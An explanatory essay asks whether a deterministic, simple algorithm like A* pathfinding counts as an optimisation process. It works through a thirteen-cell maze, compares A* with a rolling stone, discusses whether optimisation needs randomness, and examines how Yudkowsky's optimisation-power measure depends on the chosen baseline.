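# Can a deterministic, simple process such as A* pathfinding be an optimisation process?

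## What is being asked, and how do A* and a rolling stone behave?

An optimisation process brings about outcomes that rank high in some ordering. Standard examples are natural selection and chess programs. The ordering might be someone's tastes or the length of a route, and it doesn't have to exist in anyone's mind. Writers who use the term mostly agree on this much, but they disagree about what else a process needs to qualify. Very simple processes show this disagreement most clearly.

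A* (pronounced "A star") is a short, deterministic algorithm that finds a shortest path between two places on a map. Game programmers use it to move characters around. Because it involves no chance, anyone with the map and enough patience could work out its answer by hand before the program ran. A stone rolling down a hill also follows fixed laws, and it ends up somewhere low. If we call A* an optimisation process, someone could ask why the stone should not be one too, and then rivers and planets. But if we say A* is not one, it is hard to explain why a chess program would be, since it can be just as deterministic and is only longer.

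The pairing of A* with a stone goes back to the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, an October 2008 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence. The post scores a process by how small a share of the possible outcomes is at least as good as the one it reached. A reader objected that the score doesn't account for the terrain. A process that climbs the only hill in a landscape seems less powerful than one that finds the highest of many peaks, but if outcomes are ranked by height and the two landscapes are the same size, the two summits are equally improbable and the processes score the same. A reply said that this objection concerns effort, which is measured separately and varies with the mind doing the work, so a problem that one mind solves with "a short program like water running downhill" will stump another. A later comment said the reader's reasoning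 led to the strange conclusion that checkers needs no optimisation at all, since somebody had recently written a program that plays provably correct checkers, and a player can therefore solve the game as deterministically as water runs downhill.

Several readers objected to that. One argued that even if a solution is known and deterministic, producing it may still have taken optimisation. Another asked where, between flowing water and firing neurons, a process stops being simple and deterministic, since people would look simple to a smart enough mind.

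In answer to this last worry, a commenter wrote that a process can be deterministic and fairly simple and still count, and that an AI that uses A* to find the best path across a maze might be a specialised example. An observer can predict where the AI will finish more accurately than which way it will turn at a given junction, and "you can't always do so for a stone rolling down a hill". The commenter was unsure about this argument because something similar seemed to hold for the checkers program. Another comment described the checkers solver as an optimisation process, the most powerful one possible for its single task, and said that its being deterministic or provably correct was "entirely irrelevant".

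Determinism, simplicity and predictability are different properties, though the thread runs them together. Simple deterministic things are often predictable, but not always. A pseudo-random number generator can be a few lines long and is fully deterministic, yet its next output looks random to anyone who doesn't know its starting number. A fair die is simple and random, yet the average of ten thousand rolls is very predictable. Whether A* counts as an optimisation process may depend on only one of these properties, or on none of them, so it helps to define the terms first.

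### The terms

A *state* is a description of a system at one moment, with enough detail for the system's rules to determine what can happen next. A *process* is a succession of states under those rules. Its *outcome* is the state that an observer chooses to judge. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), a forum post on the theory of optimisation, allows two ways to choose it: run the system for a set number of steps, or run it until it enters one of a set of final states picked beforehand. For a rolling stone, the natural choice is the state in which it comes to rest.

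A process is *deterministic* if its present state and rules fix every later state, and *stochastic* if some steps depend on chance. IBM's *What are optimization algorithms?* describes deterministic algorithms as following well-defined rules and giving the same result from the same starting point, and randomised ones as selecting some of their steps at random. A* is deterministic as long as the program uses a fixed rule to choose between options that look equally good. The usual description of A* doesn't specify how to break these ties.

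Here, *simple* means short to describe. Red Blob Games' *Introduction to the A* Algorithm* (2014), an interactive tutorial for programmers, gives the main body of A* in under twenty lines of Python. A short description doesn't imply a short running time, since the same lines could search a map with a million junctions.

An *objective* is a quantity that scores states or outcomes, such as the length of a path. A *preference ordering* only ranks outcomes from worse to better, without specifying by how much, and any objective yields one. Neither term implies that anything has wants, so "shorter is better" is a preference ordering even if nobody cares about the path.

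The 2008 comment also blurs the distinction between the search and the walk that follows it when it refers to the way the AI will turn at an intersection. A* only computes a list of moves, and Red Blob Games stresses that somebody else has to decide whether a move means stepping onto a tile, opening a door or swimming. In the search, a state consists of the cells examined so far with their recorded costs, and the outcome is a path. In the walk, a state is a position in the maze, and the outcome is the place where the walker stops. A stone has a position but no list of moves, so it should be compared with a walker that first runs A* and then follows the resulting path, although nearly everything interesting about that walker happens during the search.

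### How A* finds a path

Programs that search a map using a rough estimate of direction are older than A*. Doran and Michie (1966), in *Experiments with the Graph Traverser program*, described an automatic method for finding a path between two specified points of a network. The method scored intermediate states by how many features they shared with the goal. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published A* two years later.

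The input is a graph, which means a set of locations and the connections between them, with a cost on each connection. In a maze the locations are cells, two cells connect if they share an open side, and every move costs 1. The program attaches three numbers to each cell it comes across:

- *g* is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to this cell.
- *h* is an estimate of the cost still to come, from this cell to the goal. The programmer supplies the rule for computing it, known as the heuristic.
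- *f* = *g* + *h*, an estimate of the total cost of a path that passes through this cell.

It also keeps a list, the *frontier*, of cells that the search has found but not yet explored from. At first the frontier contains only the start cell, with *g* = 0. The program then repeats these steps.

1. Take the cell with the lowest *f* off the frontier.
2. If that cell is the goal, stop. Each cell carries a note of the cell that led to it, and following these notes backwards from the goal gives the path.
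3. Otherwise *expand* the cell. For each open neighbour, work out what it would cost to get there through this cell. If the neighbour is new, or this route is cheaper than the one on record, write down the new *g* and the cell it came from, and put the neighbour on the frontier.

A* tests whether a cell is the goal only when it removes that cell from the frontier, which matters when some steps take longer than others. Suppose the direct road from start to goal takes 10 minutes, and a detour through a village has two legs of 1 minute each. Expanding the start adds both the goal (at 10 minutes) and the village (at 1 minute) to the frontier. A program that stopped as soon as it reached the goal would return the slower road. A* removes the village first, reaches the goal again at 2 minutes, updates the goal's recorded time, and then removes the goal and finishes.

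A heuristic *h* is *admissible* if it never overestimates the remaining cost. If *h* is admissible, then the first time A* takes the goal off the frontier, the path it has found is a shortest one. Red Blob Games states this guarantee without proof. The proof is short and assumes that every move has a positive cost, as *Heuristic Search for Planning under Uncertainty* says classical models of heuristic search do.

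Let L be the length of a shortest path, and suppose that the goal is about to come off the frontier with a *g* larger than L. On any shortest path, let n be the first cell that the search has not yet expanded at its correct cost. The search expanded the start at its correct cost, zero, so n comes after the start. When the search expanded the cell just before n, it found n's correct cost and put n on the frontier with that cost, where it remains. Because *h* never overestimates, this entry's *f* is at most L. At the goal no distance remains, so *h* is zero and *f* equals *g*, which is larger than L. The entry for n therefore has a lower *f* than the goal entry about to come off, so step 1 would not take that goal entry next. This contradicts the supposition, so the goal can only come off with a *g* of exactly L.

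This argument doesn't depend on chance or on having a good heuristic. It holds even for an estimate of zero everywhere, which is admissible but gives the search no guidance. According to Red Blob Games, as the heuristic shrinks, A* turns into Dijkstra's algorithm, which spreads out from the start in order of path cost without favouring the direction of the goal. As the heuristic grows, A* turns into greedy best-first search, which ranks nodes by *h* alone and no longer guarantees an optimal path.

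### A maze of thirteen cells

A small maze shows all of this with numbers that a reader can check. It has five columns and three rows, with row 1 at the bottom, and (x,y) means column x, row y. Walls fill (4,1) and (4,2), which leaves thirteen open cells. The start is (1,2) and the goal is (5,2). Moves go up, down, left or right and cost 1 each. The heuristic *h* is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls. It is admissible, since no single move can bring a walker more than one cell closer and walls can only make the journey longer. These are its values:

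| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 4 (start) | 3 | 2 | wall | 0 (goal) |
| Row 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | wall | 1 |

Two tie-breaking rules make the program deterministic. Among cells with equal *f*, it takes the one with the lowest *h*, and if *h* is also equal, it takes the upper cell first. The run then goes as follows.

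| Step | Cell taken off the frontier | *g* | *h* | *f* | New cells on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,2), the start | 0 | 4 | 4 | (1,3), (2,2), (1,1) |
| 2 | (2,2) | 1 | 3 | 4 | (2,3), (3,2), (2,1) |
| 3 | (3,2) | 2 | 2 | 4 | (3,3), (3,1) |
| 4 | (3,3) | 3 | 3 | 6 | (4,3) |
| 5 | (4,3) | 4 | 2 | 6 | (5,3) |
| 6 | (5,3) | 5 | 1 | 6 | (5,2) |
| 7 | (5,2), the goal | 6 | 0 | 6 | none; the search stops |

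For three steps the search heads straight for the goal with *f* at 4, the number of moves the trip would take without walls. At (3,2) it runs into the wall. Every cell left on the frontier now has an *f* of 6, so the program has in effect raised its estimate of the whole journey from four moves to six. The tie rules pick (3,3), and from there the way round the top is clear. A* expands six cells before it selects the goal, and it returns a path of six moves: right, right, up, right, right, down. When it stops, five cells are still on the frontier, and it has never added (5,1), the corner cell below the goal.

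The path is one of three that are equally short. Each reaches (3,3) after three moves, two right and one up in any order. The tie rules determine which of the three the program returns, but don't affect the length or the final cell. Reversing the second tie rule, so that lower cells come first, adds one expansion. The search then tries (3,1), finds a dead end, moves on to (3,3) and returns the same path.

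With *h* set to zero everywhere, A* uses only *g* and expands cells in order of their distance from the start. It expands one cell at distance 0, three at distance 1, three at distance 2, two at distance 3 and one each at distances 4 and 5, eleven in total, and then selects the goal at distance 6. The path is just as short as with the heuristic, which only reduced the number of cells expanded by five. That saving is trivial here but large on a big map.

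Six expansions is the fewest possible in this maze for any search that works outward from the start, uses only the graph and this heuristic, and guarantees a shortest path. At (3,2), for example, *f* is 4. If (4,2) were open, the heuristic values would be the same, but a four-move path would run straight through it. A search that didn't check the neighbours of (3,2) could not distinguish the two mazes, so it could not guarantee that six moves was the minimum. The same reasoning applies to the start and (2,2). The other three expansions, at (3,3), (4,3) and (5,3), are on the only route to the goal.

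The guarantee fails when the heuristic overestimates. In the same maze, if the heuristic values at (2,2) and (1,3) are raised to 8, when the true remaining distance from each is 5, and all other values stay the same, the *f* of those two cells becomes 9. The search now avoids them and goes down to (1,1), along the bottom to (3,1), up to (3,2) and (3,3), and over the top. It selects the goal with *f* at 8 while the two cells are still on the frontier, and returns a path two moves longer than the shortest one. This program is as deterministic as the original and differs from it in only two numbers, so determinism alone cannot be what makes A* good at finding short paths.

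### The stone

A stone can roll through the same maze if we treat *h* as height. The start is then at height 4, and the goal is at the bottom, at height 0. The stone follows *steepest descent*, moving to the lowest neighbouring cell at each step and stopping when no neighbour is lower than its current cell. If two neighbours tie for lowest, it moves sideways rather than up or down in the maze. Like A*, this rule is short and deterministic.

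From (1,2), at height 4, the stone's neighbours have heights 5, 5 and 3, so it rolls right to (2,2), then right again to (3,2), at height 2. The open neighbours of (3,2) are (2,2), (3,3) and (3,1), all at height 3, and the wall blocks the fourth side. The stone therefore stops after two moves, still four moves from the goal by the only open route.

The pocket at (3,2) is a *local minimum*, a point lower than all its neighbours though perhaps not the lowest of all. A comment in the 2008 thread describes the opposite case, a hill climber that gets "stuck on a local maximum" in a mountain range. Whether a point is a local minimum depends on both the heights and the permitted moves. If the stone could hop two cells at a time, it would clear the wall from (3,2) and land on the goal, so the pocket would no longer be a local minimum. A reply in *Measuring Optimization Power* makes the related point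 that the neighbourhood of a problem as a human sees it differs from the neighbourhood of DNA strands that natural selection works on.

The sideways rule doesn't affect this run because no tie arises, but it can matter if the stone starts elsewhere. For example, (3,3) has two neighbours at height 2, the pocket below and (4,3) to the right. Under the sideways rule, the stone goes right and rolls down to the goal, whereas under the opposite rule it would drop into the pocket and stay there.

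Gradient descent, a smooth relative of steepest descent, computes the slope at the current point and takes a small step downhill. *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives an example, a program of a few lines that finds the square root of two. It does this by reducing (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2. The program starts from a guess of 1.0, where the slope is −4, and with a step size of one thousandth its next guess is 1.004. It continues until the slope is almost zero. Because the stopping test checks only the slope, the program would stop at once with a wrong answer if it started at exactly zero, where the curve has a small peak. If it started at −1, it would move to the negative root. The result of such a process depends on its starting point, as it does for the stone.

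A real stone's motion is more complicated than that of the stone on the grid. It has momentum, so it can roll through a shallow dip and over a low rise beyond. Friction drains its energy, so it can stop partway down a gentle slope that steepest descent would have followed to the bottom. On the grid, the stone's position determines its next move, but on a hillside its speed and direction matter too, so two stones at the same spot may move differently. Cremer and Vrajitoru's *Heuristic Predictive Path Search in a Physical Puzzle* covers a similar case, in which a program steers a marble through a simulated three-dimensional maze by rotating the maze. Because the simulation is physically accurate, the program cannot predict with certainty how a given rotation will affect the marble, and the algorithms build a graph of the puzzle's physical states from past observations. The grid stone has none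 of these complications, so it is a poor model of a real stone but useful to compare with A*, since both use the same maze and the same numbers, and neither involves chance.

A* and the stone both start by visiting (1,2), (2,2) and (3,2). At the wall, A* then expands (3,3), which has a higher *h* than the cell before it. Steepest descent does not allow that step. A* can take it because its frontier lists every option the search has found but not yet tried. If the current path leads nowhere, the program picks the best of the rest, however far away it is. In the version of the run that tries (3,1) first, the search goes from there directly to (3,3), two cells away, which no rolling object could do. The stone has no such list, so once it is in the pocket, nothing in its state records that there was another way to go.

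The stone lacks both A*'s frontier, the list of untried cells, and any counterpart to *g*, the running count of cost. Greedy best-first search shows that the frontier is enough to escape the pocket without *g*. It keeps a frontier like A* but, like the stone, goes by *h* alone. In this maze, again taking upper cells before lower ones, it expands the same six cells as A* and returns the same six-move path. In harder mazes, keeping count of the cost guarantees that the path out is also a shortest one.

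## Does optimisation need randomness?

Optimisation does not seem to need randomness, even though natural selection works on random mutations and many well-known optimisation methods draw random numbers. A* finds a shortest path without using chance. Several optimisation methods in everyday use are also deterministic, and most of the others get their random numbers from a deterministic program.

### Methods without chance

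The simplex method solves planning problems in which costs and benefits grow in proportion to quantity, such as how much of each product a factory should make with limited labour and materials. The plans that stay within the limits form a solid with flat faces, and one of its corners is a best plan. The method starts at a corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one until no neighbouring corner is better. Problems of this type have no pockets like the one that traps the stone, so this final corner is a best plan overall. The method is deterministic if it uses a fixed rule for choosing between edges.

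Branch and bound divides the possible solutions into groups and calculates a limit on how good any solution in each group could be. It discards any group whose limit is no better than a solution it already has. The *f* values in A* are similar limits. When A* stops in the thirteen-cell maze, all five cells left on the frontier have an *f* of 6, so no route through any of them can take fewer than six moves.

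Gradient descent with a fixed step size involves no chance either. *More About Search* (Platt, 2013) gives a similar example, a program that tries to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The program counts the attacking pairs and makes whichever single move lowers the count most.

### Replacing noise with a seed

Other methods do use chance, for example a hill climber that jumps somewhere random whenever it gets stuck. Programmers usually give such a program a pseudo-random number generator rather than a physical source of noise. The generator's whole output follows from its starting number, the *seed*, so fixing the seed makes the hill climber deterministic. It then makes the same jumps on every run, and its solutions are in practice as good as before. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Worse Than Random*, observes that a programmer whose hill climber performs badly adjusts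 the formula that sets the odds of each jump, rather than looking for a better source of noise.

A program that gets its random numbers from hardware can switch to a seeded pseudorandom generator, which is deterministic, and still find equally good solutions in about the same time. If optimisation needed randomness, this switch would stop the program from being an optimiser. Someone could accept that, but then most software called stochastic optimisation would not be optimisation, because it uses pseudorandom generators.

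The argument depends on the generator's numbers containing no pattern that matters to the problem. This condition is usually easy to meet. Wolfram Science's *Randomized algorithms* notes that even linear congruential generators almost always suffice, though they only multiply the last number by a constant, add another constant and keep the remainder after a division. But a commenter on *Worse Than Random* recalled a simulation of the Ising model, a grid of tiny interacting magnets, in which one result was off by about 20 standard deviations because outputs 63 places apart were subtly related. The substitution also requires that nobody who knows the seed is working against the program, and that there are enough seeds. A 32-bit seed allows only about 4.3 billion different runs.

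According to Quanta Magazine's *How Randomness Improves Algorithms* (2023), Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson proved in 1994 that either every problem that programs can solve efficiently with randomness also has a fast deterministic algorithm, or many notoriously difficult problems are actually easy. Computer scientists think the second possibility is very unlikely. The open question is about speed, since a deterministic program could always work through every possible sequence of coin tosses, but it might take far too long.

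### What chance is good for

Randomness is still useful, for example when the stone gets stuck. Suppose that whenever the stone stops short of the goal, somebody drops it on a random open cell, with all thirteen equally likely. It reaches the goal from seven of them: the five cells of the top row, the goal itself and (5,1) below it. It ends up in the pocket at (3,2) from the other six, which are the left-hand block of rows 1 and 2. Each drop succeeds with probability 7/13, so reaching the goal takes 13/7 drops on average, or about 1.9.

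A fixed list of the thirteen cells also works. At most six of them can fail, so the stone reaches the goal by the seventh drop. With random drops, there is about a 1 in 224 chance that seven are not enough, and no number of drops guarantees success. But a list that happens to begin with the six bad cells takes seven drops every time, compared with an average of 1.9 for random drops. Someone who doesn't know which cells are bad could shuffle the list once and then follow it, which takes 1.75 drops on average and never more than seven.

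Simulated annealing gets out of a pocket without starting again. Platt compares it to a ball rolling over a surface while somebody shakes the world, less and less over time. In the usual version, the program proposes a random move and always accepts it if it doesn't lead uphill. If the move leads uphill by ΔE, the program accepts it with probability exp(−ΔE/T), where T, called the temperature, is a number the program gradually lowers.

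In the pocket, every open neighbour of the stone is one unit higher. The program accepts such a move with probability 0.37 at a temperature of 1, and about 1 in 22,000 at 0.1. A single step up to (3,3) is enough, because the stone can roll down to the goal from there. The goal's neighbours are also only one unit higher than the goal, so the random moves that free the stone from the pocket can also take it off the goal. But the goal is two units lower than the pocket. If the program proposes each of the four directions equally often and leaves the stone in place when a wall blocks the move, then at a constant temperature T the stone spends exp(2/T) times as long at the goal as in the pocket, which is about 7 times as long at a temperature of 1 and about 55 times at 0.5. Slow cooling therefore moves the stone towards the goal while it can still climb, and then keeps it there.

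Chance also helps when the searcher knows little about the problem. Tim Palmer, a meteorologist writing for the World Economic Forum (2022), gives the example of finding the best starting conditions for a weather forecast, which means finding the highest point of a very complicated function. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* argues for annealing because it needs no knowledge of the problem beyond the objective, though the same is true of a program that tests every neighbour in a fixed order. But a fixed order may match a regularity in the problem. If someone estimates the average height of a wave by measuring it at intervals of exactly one wavelength, every measurement could land on a peak. Random spacing makes this very unlikely. So do certain deterministic sequences designed to spread points evenly, which, according to Wolfram Science, usually do better than random points for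 computing integrals.

### The dispute over "Worse Than Random"

Yudkowsky claims in *Worse Than Random* that adding randomness improves a method only if some step of the original does worse than random. He says anyone who can see this should be able to use the same knowledge to build an even better method without randomness. His example is a lock with 160,000 combinations. A lockpicker who keeps entering 0-0-0-0 either opens it on the first try or never does. Random guessing is better, taking 160,000 tries on average, but it can repeat combinations, so after 160,000 tries there is still a 37% chance that the lock is shut. Trying the combinations in order takes about 80,000 tries on average and never more than 160,000. He allows for exceptions against an intelligent opponent, or when using all the available knowledge would take more effort than it saves.

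This follows from an averaging argument. A randomised method is a mixture of deterministic ones, so on average it cannot do better than the best of them. Suppose the stone always moves sideways when two neighbours tie for lowest. From a random starting cell, it then reaches the goal with probability 7/13. If it always moves up or down instead, the probability is 4/13. If it tosses a coin at each tie, the probability is 3/8, which is between the two, so a person who knew the maze would choose sideways. In *Why Be Random?*, Icard describes the counterpart in Bayesian decision theory, where basing a decision on a coin toss is rational only if the options look equally attractive.

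One commenter objected with the example of quicksort, a sorting program that picks an item called the pivot, separates the rest into smaller and larger items, and sorts each part the same way. If it always picks the first item and the list is already in order, a thousand items take 499,500 comparisons, against about 11,000 on average with random pivots. Nearly sorted lists are common, so this slowdown matters. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the middle item works perfectly on sorted lists, and that the median of three items is a good pivot in practice. But an attacker who knows a fixed rule can build a list to defeat it, which isn't possible if the attacker can't foresee the pivots.

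Another commenter imagined a four-digit lock whose code secretly advances by 2,571 after every try. The commenter thought that counting upwards or repeating one code would fail, but that random guessing would eventually succeed. In fact, repeating any code opens the lock within 10,000 tries, because 2,571 and 10,000 have no common factor greater than 1 and the lock's code therefore passes through all 10,000 values. Counting upwards does fail for nine starting codes out of ten. Still, a lockpicker who doesn't know how the lock behaves can't tell which fixed sequence will work, which is a fair reason to guess at random.

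A better objection involves no opponent. Two identical copies of a person must each say "zero" or "one" without communicating, and each wins $10 if their answers differ. Any fixed rule makes them give the same answer and lose, but they win half the time if each tosses a coin. A seeded random number generator would not help if both copies had the same seed. They need some difference between them, and serial numbers would work better than coins.

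The argument continued the next day under Yudkowsky's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), a post about a program that combines yes-or-no predictions from several experts. Each expert starts with the same weight and loses half of it after every mistake, and the program chooses the answer with more total weight. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 10 mistakes, the program makes at most 33. A version that chooses an answer at random, in proportion to the weights, makes at most about 19 on average. Yudkowsky traced this apparent gain to the different worst cases the proofs consider. The deterministic proof allows for an adversary who can foresee every prediction and make it wrong, while the randomised proof assumes that the adversary cannot foresee the random choices. The lower limit would no longer hold if the adversary had a copy of the random numbers. He predicted that the deterministic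 version would do better on ordinary data, and a commenter who simulated both with independent experts reported that it did.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, accepted the averaging argument in the comments but pointed out that it only applies if one fixes the probability of each input. Often nobody knows those probabilities, and a programmer wants the method to work on any input. His example amounts to a task with 1,000 boxes, 250 of which contain a coin. The coins are either all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to find out which. For any deterministic method, some arrangement of the coins forces it to open 251 boxes, whereas a method that opens boxes at random finds a coin after about four on average, however the coins are arranged.

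One reader complained that this compares a worst case with an average, but Aaronson averaged over the method's own random choices and assumed the worst arrangement of coins for both methods. Yudkowsky didn't dispute the mathematics. He objected to the habit of treating the environment as an opponent who can read every part of the program except its random numbers. Aaronson seems right that people who write software for unknown users have good reason to think this way. His example shows that randomness can make a search much faster in the worst case, but a deterministic searcher still gets the right answer after at most 251 boxes.

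### No free lunch

Neither deterministic nor stochastic methods are better on all problems. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any advantage an algorithm has on one class of problems comes with a matching disadvantage on another. In an earlier paper, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, they wrote that all search algorithms perform exactly the same when averaged over all possible cost functions. This holds for both deterministic and stochastic algorithms, provided they never check the same point twice and effort is measured only by the number of checks.

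In the maze, for example, suppose the heights are removed and the goal is hidden in one of the thirteen cells, each equally likely. A searcher learns only whether the cell it has just checked is the goal. Searching row by row finds the goal in seven checks on average, as does searching in any other fixed order or in a shuffled order.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) compares algorithms with purely random search. Any algorithm loses to random search on as many functions as it wins, once the size of each win and loss is taken into account. But this comparison includes a vast number of functions with no structure. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* works out the exact conditions under which such results hold for a given distribution of problems, and concludes that one can't expect them to be met. Hill climbing works in practice because good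 points often have good neighbours. A method gets its advantage from this kind of match between its rule and the problem, and both random and deterministic methods can have it.

### Natural selection

Natural selection looks like the strongest case for randomness, since mutation supplies the new variants. It combines variation, which produces new types, with retention, which keeps some of them at the expense of others. *Worse Than Random* gives all the credit to selection. A commenter replied that one might as well say an engine's power comes from the fuel. The comparison is fair in one respect, because selection soon stops without new variants, but this doesn't show that the variants have to be random.

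Suppose twelve switches all start in the wrong position, and a score shows how many are right. Setting all twelve at random on every try takes 4,096 tries on average to get them all right. Flipping one random switch at a time, and undoing the flip if the score falls, takes about 37. Flipping each switch once in a fixed order, with the same rule for undoing, takes 12. Nearly all of the improvement comes from keeping correct flips, and replacing the random order with a fixed one adds a little more. This improvement depends on the score counting each correct switch. If it only showed whether all twelve were right, it would give no basis for keeping one flip and undoing another.

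Survival in evolution is partly luck, and a helpful mutation can vanish when the one animal carrying it dies early. But helpful variants leave more descendants on average, and this bias builds adaptations. When biologists call mutations random, they mean that whether a mutation occurs doesn't depend on whether it would help the organism. Mutations can be random in this sense even if each one has a fixed physical cause. A simulated population whose mutations come from a random number generator with a fixed seed goes through the same history on every run, and it still adapts.

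## How much has been optimised if the result was certain in advance?

If a process can optimise without chance, a measure of optimisation should give a sensible score to a result that someone could have predicted. Yudkowsky's measure, optimisation power, seems badly suited to this because it scores a result by how improbable it was, and the result isn't improbable to someone who knows both A* and the maze.

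### Scores in the maze

Let x be the outcome that a process reaches. The *baseline* p gives the probability that each possible outcome would have if the process were absent. The optimisation power of x, in bits, is then

OP(x) = log₂(1 / p(at least as good as x)),

where p(at least as good as x) is the total baseline probability of x and of every outcome that ranks level with it or higher. One bit means that the baseline had an even chance of doing this well, and ten bits mean that it had about one chance in a thousand. If all outcomes are equally likely at baseline, the formula only requires counting them.

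If the outcomes are the thirteen open cells of the maze, all equally likely and ranked by height with lower cells better, a walker that follows A*'s path scores log₂(13) = 3.70 bits, because no other cell is as good as the goal. The stone stops in the pocket at height 2. Five cells, including the pocket, are at height 2 or lower, so the stone scores log₂(13/5) = 1.38 bits. Even a walker that never leaves the start scores 0.24 bits, because two cells are higher than the start and only the worst outcomes score zero.

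The scores also depend on the ranking. If cells are ranked by the number of moves needed to reach the goal, seven cells are at least as good as the pocket, and the stone's score drops to 0.89 bits. A*'s score stays at 3.70 bits.

We can instead treat lists of moves as the outcomes. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 lists of six moves, including those with moves into a wall, which leave the walker where it is. Three of these lists end at the goal, so A* now scores log₂(4,096/3) = 10.4 bits, although the program and the maze haven't changed. The score is different because it now measures how unlikely a random list of moves is to lead to the goal, rather than how unlikely a randomly placed walker is to be there.

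### What certainty does to the score

Someone who knows the program, its tie rules and the maze gives A*'s result a probability of 1. Since log₂(1) is zero, the formula would give zero optimisation if it used this probability. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a forum post that compares several measures, complained that anyone who wrote an optimisation algorithm would stop it from being one, because they would know where it would land. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022), a set of research notes, raises a similar puzzle. Optimisers are supposed to hit small targets, but if "small" means "improbable", the target is no longer small to anyone who knows an optimiser is at work.

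The usual answer is that the formula needs a different probability. *Measuring Optimization Power* uses how surprising the result would be if no optimisation process were present. A person can be sure that A* will reach the goal and still think that a randomly placed walker would have only a one in thirteen chance of being there.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses one probability distribution, p, for the baseline and another, pₐ, for the outcomes when the process acts. The process's score is the average of OP(x) over pₐ. A* reaches the goal with certainty, so its average is 3.70 bits. A walker that reached the goal half the time and otherwise stayed at the start would average 1.97 bits. Certainty about the outcome under pₐ therefore doesn't reduce the score, and a process scores highest when it is certain to reach the best outcome.

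Averaging also deals with a problem that a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised about a robot that solves a puzzle like a Rubik's cube. Scores add up over independent problems, so a hundred runs of A* in the same maze total 370 bits, although the program is no more powerful after the last run than after the first. The commenter suggested calling such totals the optimisation pressure exerted and measuring power by the expected score.

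Yudkowsky also meant the measure to connect with evidence. Suppose a walker is at the goal, and an observer starts with even odds between two explanations: A* moved it there, or somebody put it in a random cell. The first explanation makes this position certain and the second gives it one chance in thirteen, so the odds become 13 to 1 in favour of A*. But another commenter pointed out that the score alone doesn't justify this inference. If every optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though a result that good is unlikely without one. Likewise, a walker that has stopped in the maze's pocket scores 1.38 bits, but its position is evidence against A*, which would never have stopped there.

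Some critics still dislike a measure that depends on anyone's expectations. One wrote in a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that somebody who knew everything would never find an optimiser, and that nobody would define an atom by how well the hypothesis "there is an atom here" predicts the world. A commenter replied that optimisation power is like length, which measures objects without defining what an object is. On this view, optimisation happens when a system's state moves up an ordering, and the bits only measure how much. This commenter worked entirely with deterministic systems, which follow a single trajectory.

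This reply works for A*, since the walker goes from height 4 to height 0 regardless of the observer. But it means improbability no longer determines what counts as an optimisation process. The stone also moves down, from height 4 to height 2, so it would count too.

### What happens without the process?

The baseline now matters a great deal, and somebody has to choose it. These are the scores for three reasonable choices, with cells ranked by height:

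| Baseline | A* walker | Stone |
|---|---|---|
| A random open cell | 3.70 bits | 1.38 bits |
| Six random moves, some of them into walls | 10.42 bits | 3.19 bits |
| Six random moves through open sides only | 6.75 bits | 1.87 bits |

A* scores higher than the stone in every row. The baseline affects how large the scores are, but no baseline could make the stone score higher than A*, because every outcome at least as good as the goal is also at least as good as the pocket.

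If the baseline has only one possible outcome, A* can only score infinity or zero. If the walker would definitely have stayed at the start without A*, the baseline probability of reaching the goal is zero and A*'s score is infinite. If somebody would definitely have carried the walker to the goal anyway, A* scores zero. The measure therefore requires a spread of outcomes in the baseline, though not randomness in the process. The spread can come from chance, ignorance, or a decision to count every alternative equally.

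Alex Altair asked in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) what it means for an optimiser to be absent. The matter it is made of might be gone, or it might be present but inactive, and it isn't obvious what "inactive" means. He found the question easier to answer for an AI in a sealed box than for evolution or a forest fire.

One commenter proposed setting the baseline by replacing the optimiser's output with random noise. For an AI that can affect the world only through a network cable, the baseline would be what happens when every possible signal is equally likely. This method suits A* because its output is a list of moves, which we can replace with a random list. The second row of the table uses this baseline.

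Altair objected that forest fires and car factories don't have a clear set of outputs, that treating all outputs as equally likely needs a justification, and that random output can do far more damage than no output. For example, a car with random controls hits things, while a car with no controls stays still. The commenter thought it was a good sign that forest fires didn't fit, because a concept that covered everything would be too broad. Altair replied that forest fires definitely fit his intuitive concept of optimisation, since they consistently turn forests into burnt forests.

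The stone raises the same difficulty as the fire, because gravity moves it. Without gravity, a stone at rest would stay at the start, so its score for reaching the pocket would be infinite. If the baseline includes gravity as an ordinary part of the world, the stone reaches the pocket anyway and scores zero. Removing the stone leaves no outcome to rank. Replacing gravity with random kicks gives a score of 3.19 bits, but nothing about stones makes random kicks the natural alternative to rolling. A* is easier to separate from its surroundings, because deleting the program leaves the walker and the maze unchanged, but someone still has to decide whether the walker then stands still or wanders.

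An essay quoted in a comment on *Optimisation Measures* (2023), a sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, argues from cases like this that building the baseline means forgetting the agent while keeping everything else fixed, which requires already knowing where the agent begins and ends. We can therefore use the measure to check a suspected optimiser, but not to find one. *Selection vs Control* (2019) makes the related point that the space of possibilities is fairly objective for a process that selects among many options, whereas a controller follows just one path, so its target is small only compared with things that never happened. The walker and the stone each follow one path, but the search that A* runs beforehand at least has the whole map as its input.

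The choice of which outcomes to count also affects the score. Counting the two wall cells as places where a walker might have been raises A*'s score from 3.70 to 3.91 bits. A critic in the 2008 thread objected that search spaces are often unbounded, as in a search for the shortest program that does some task. Enlarging the space also may not make the problem harder. Compressing the human genome, for example, is probably no harder when the search covers all programs under ten gigabytes than when it covers only those under one. A baseline that gives long programs very little weight removes most of the effect that enlarging the space has on the score, and another comment suggested something similar, but someone still has to choose the weights.

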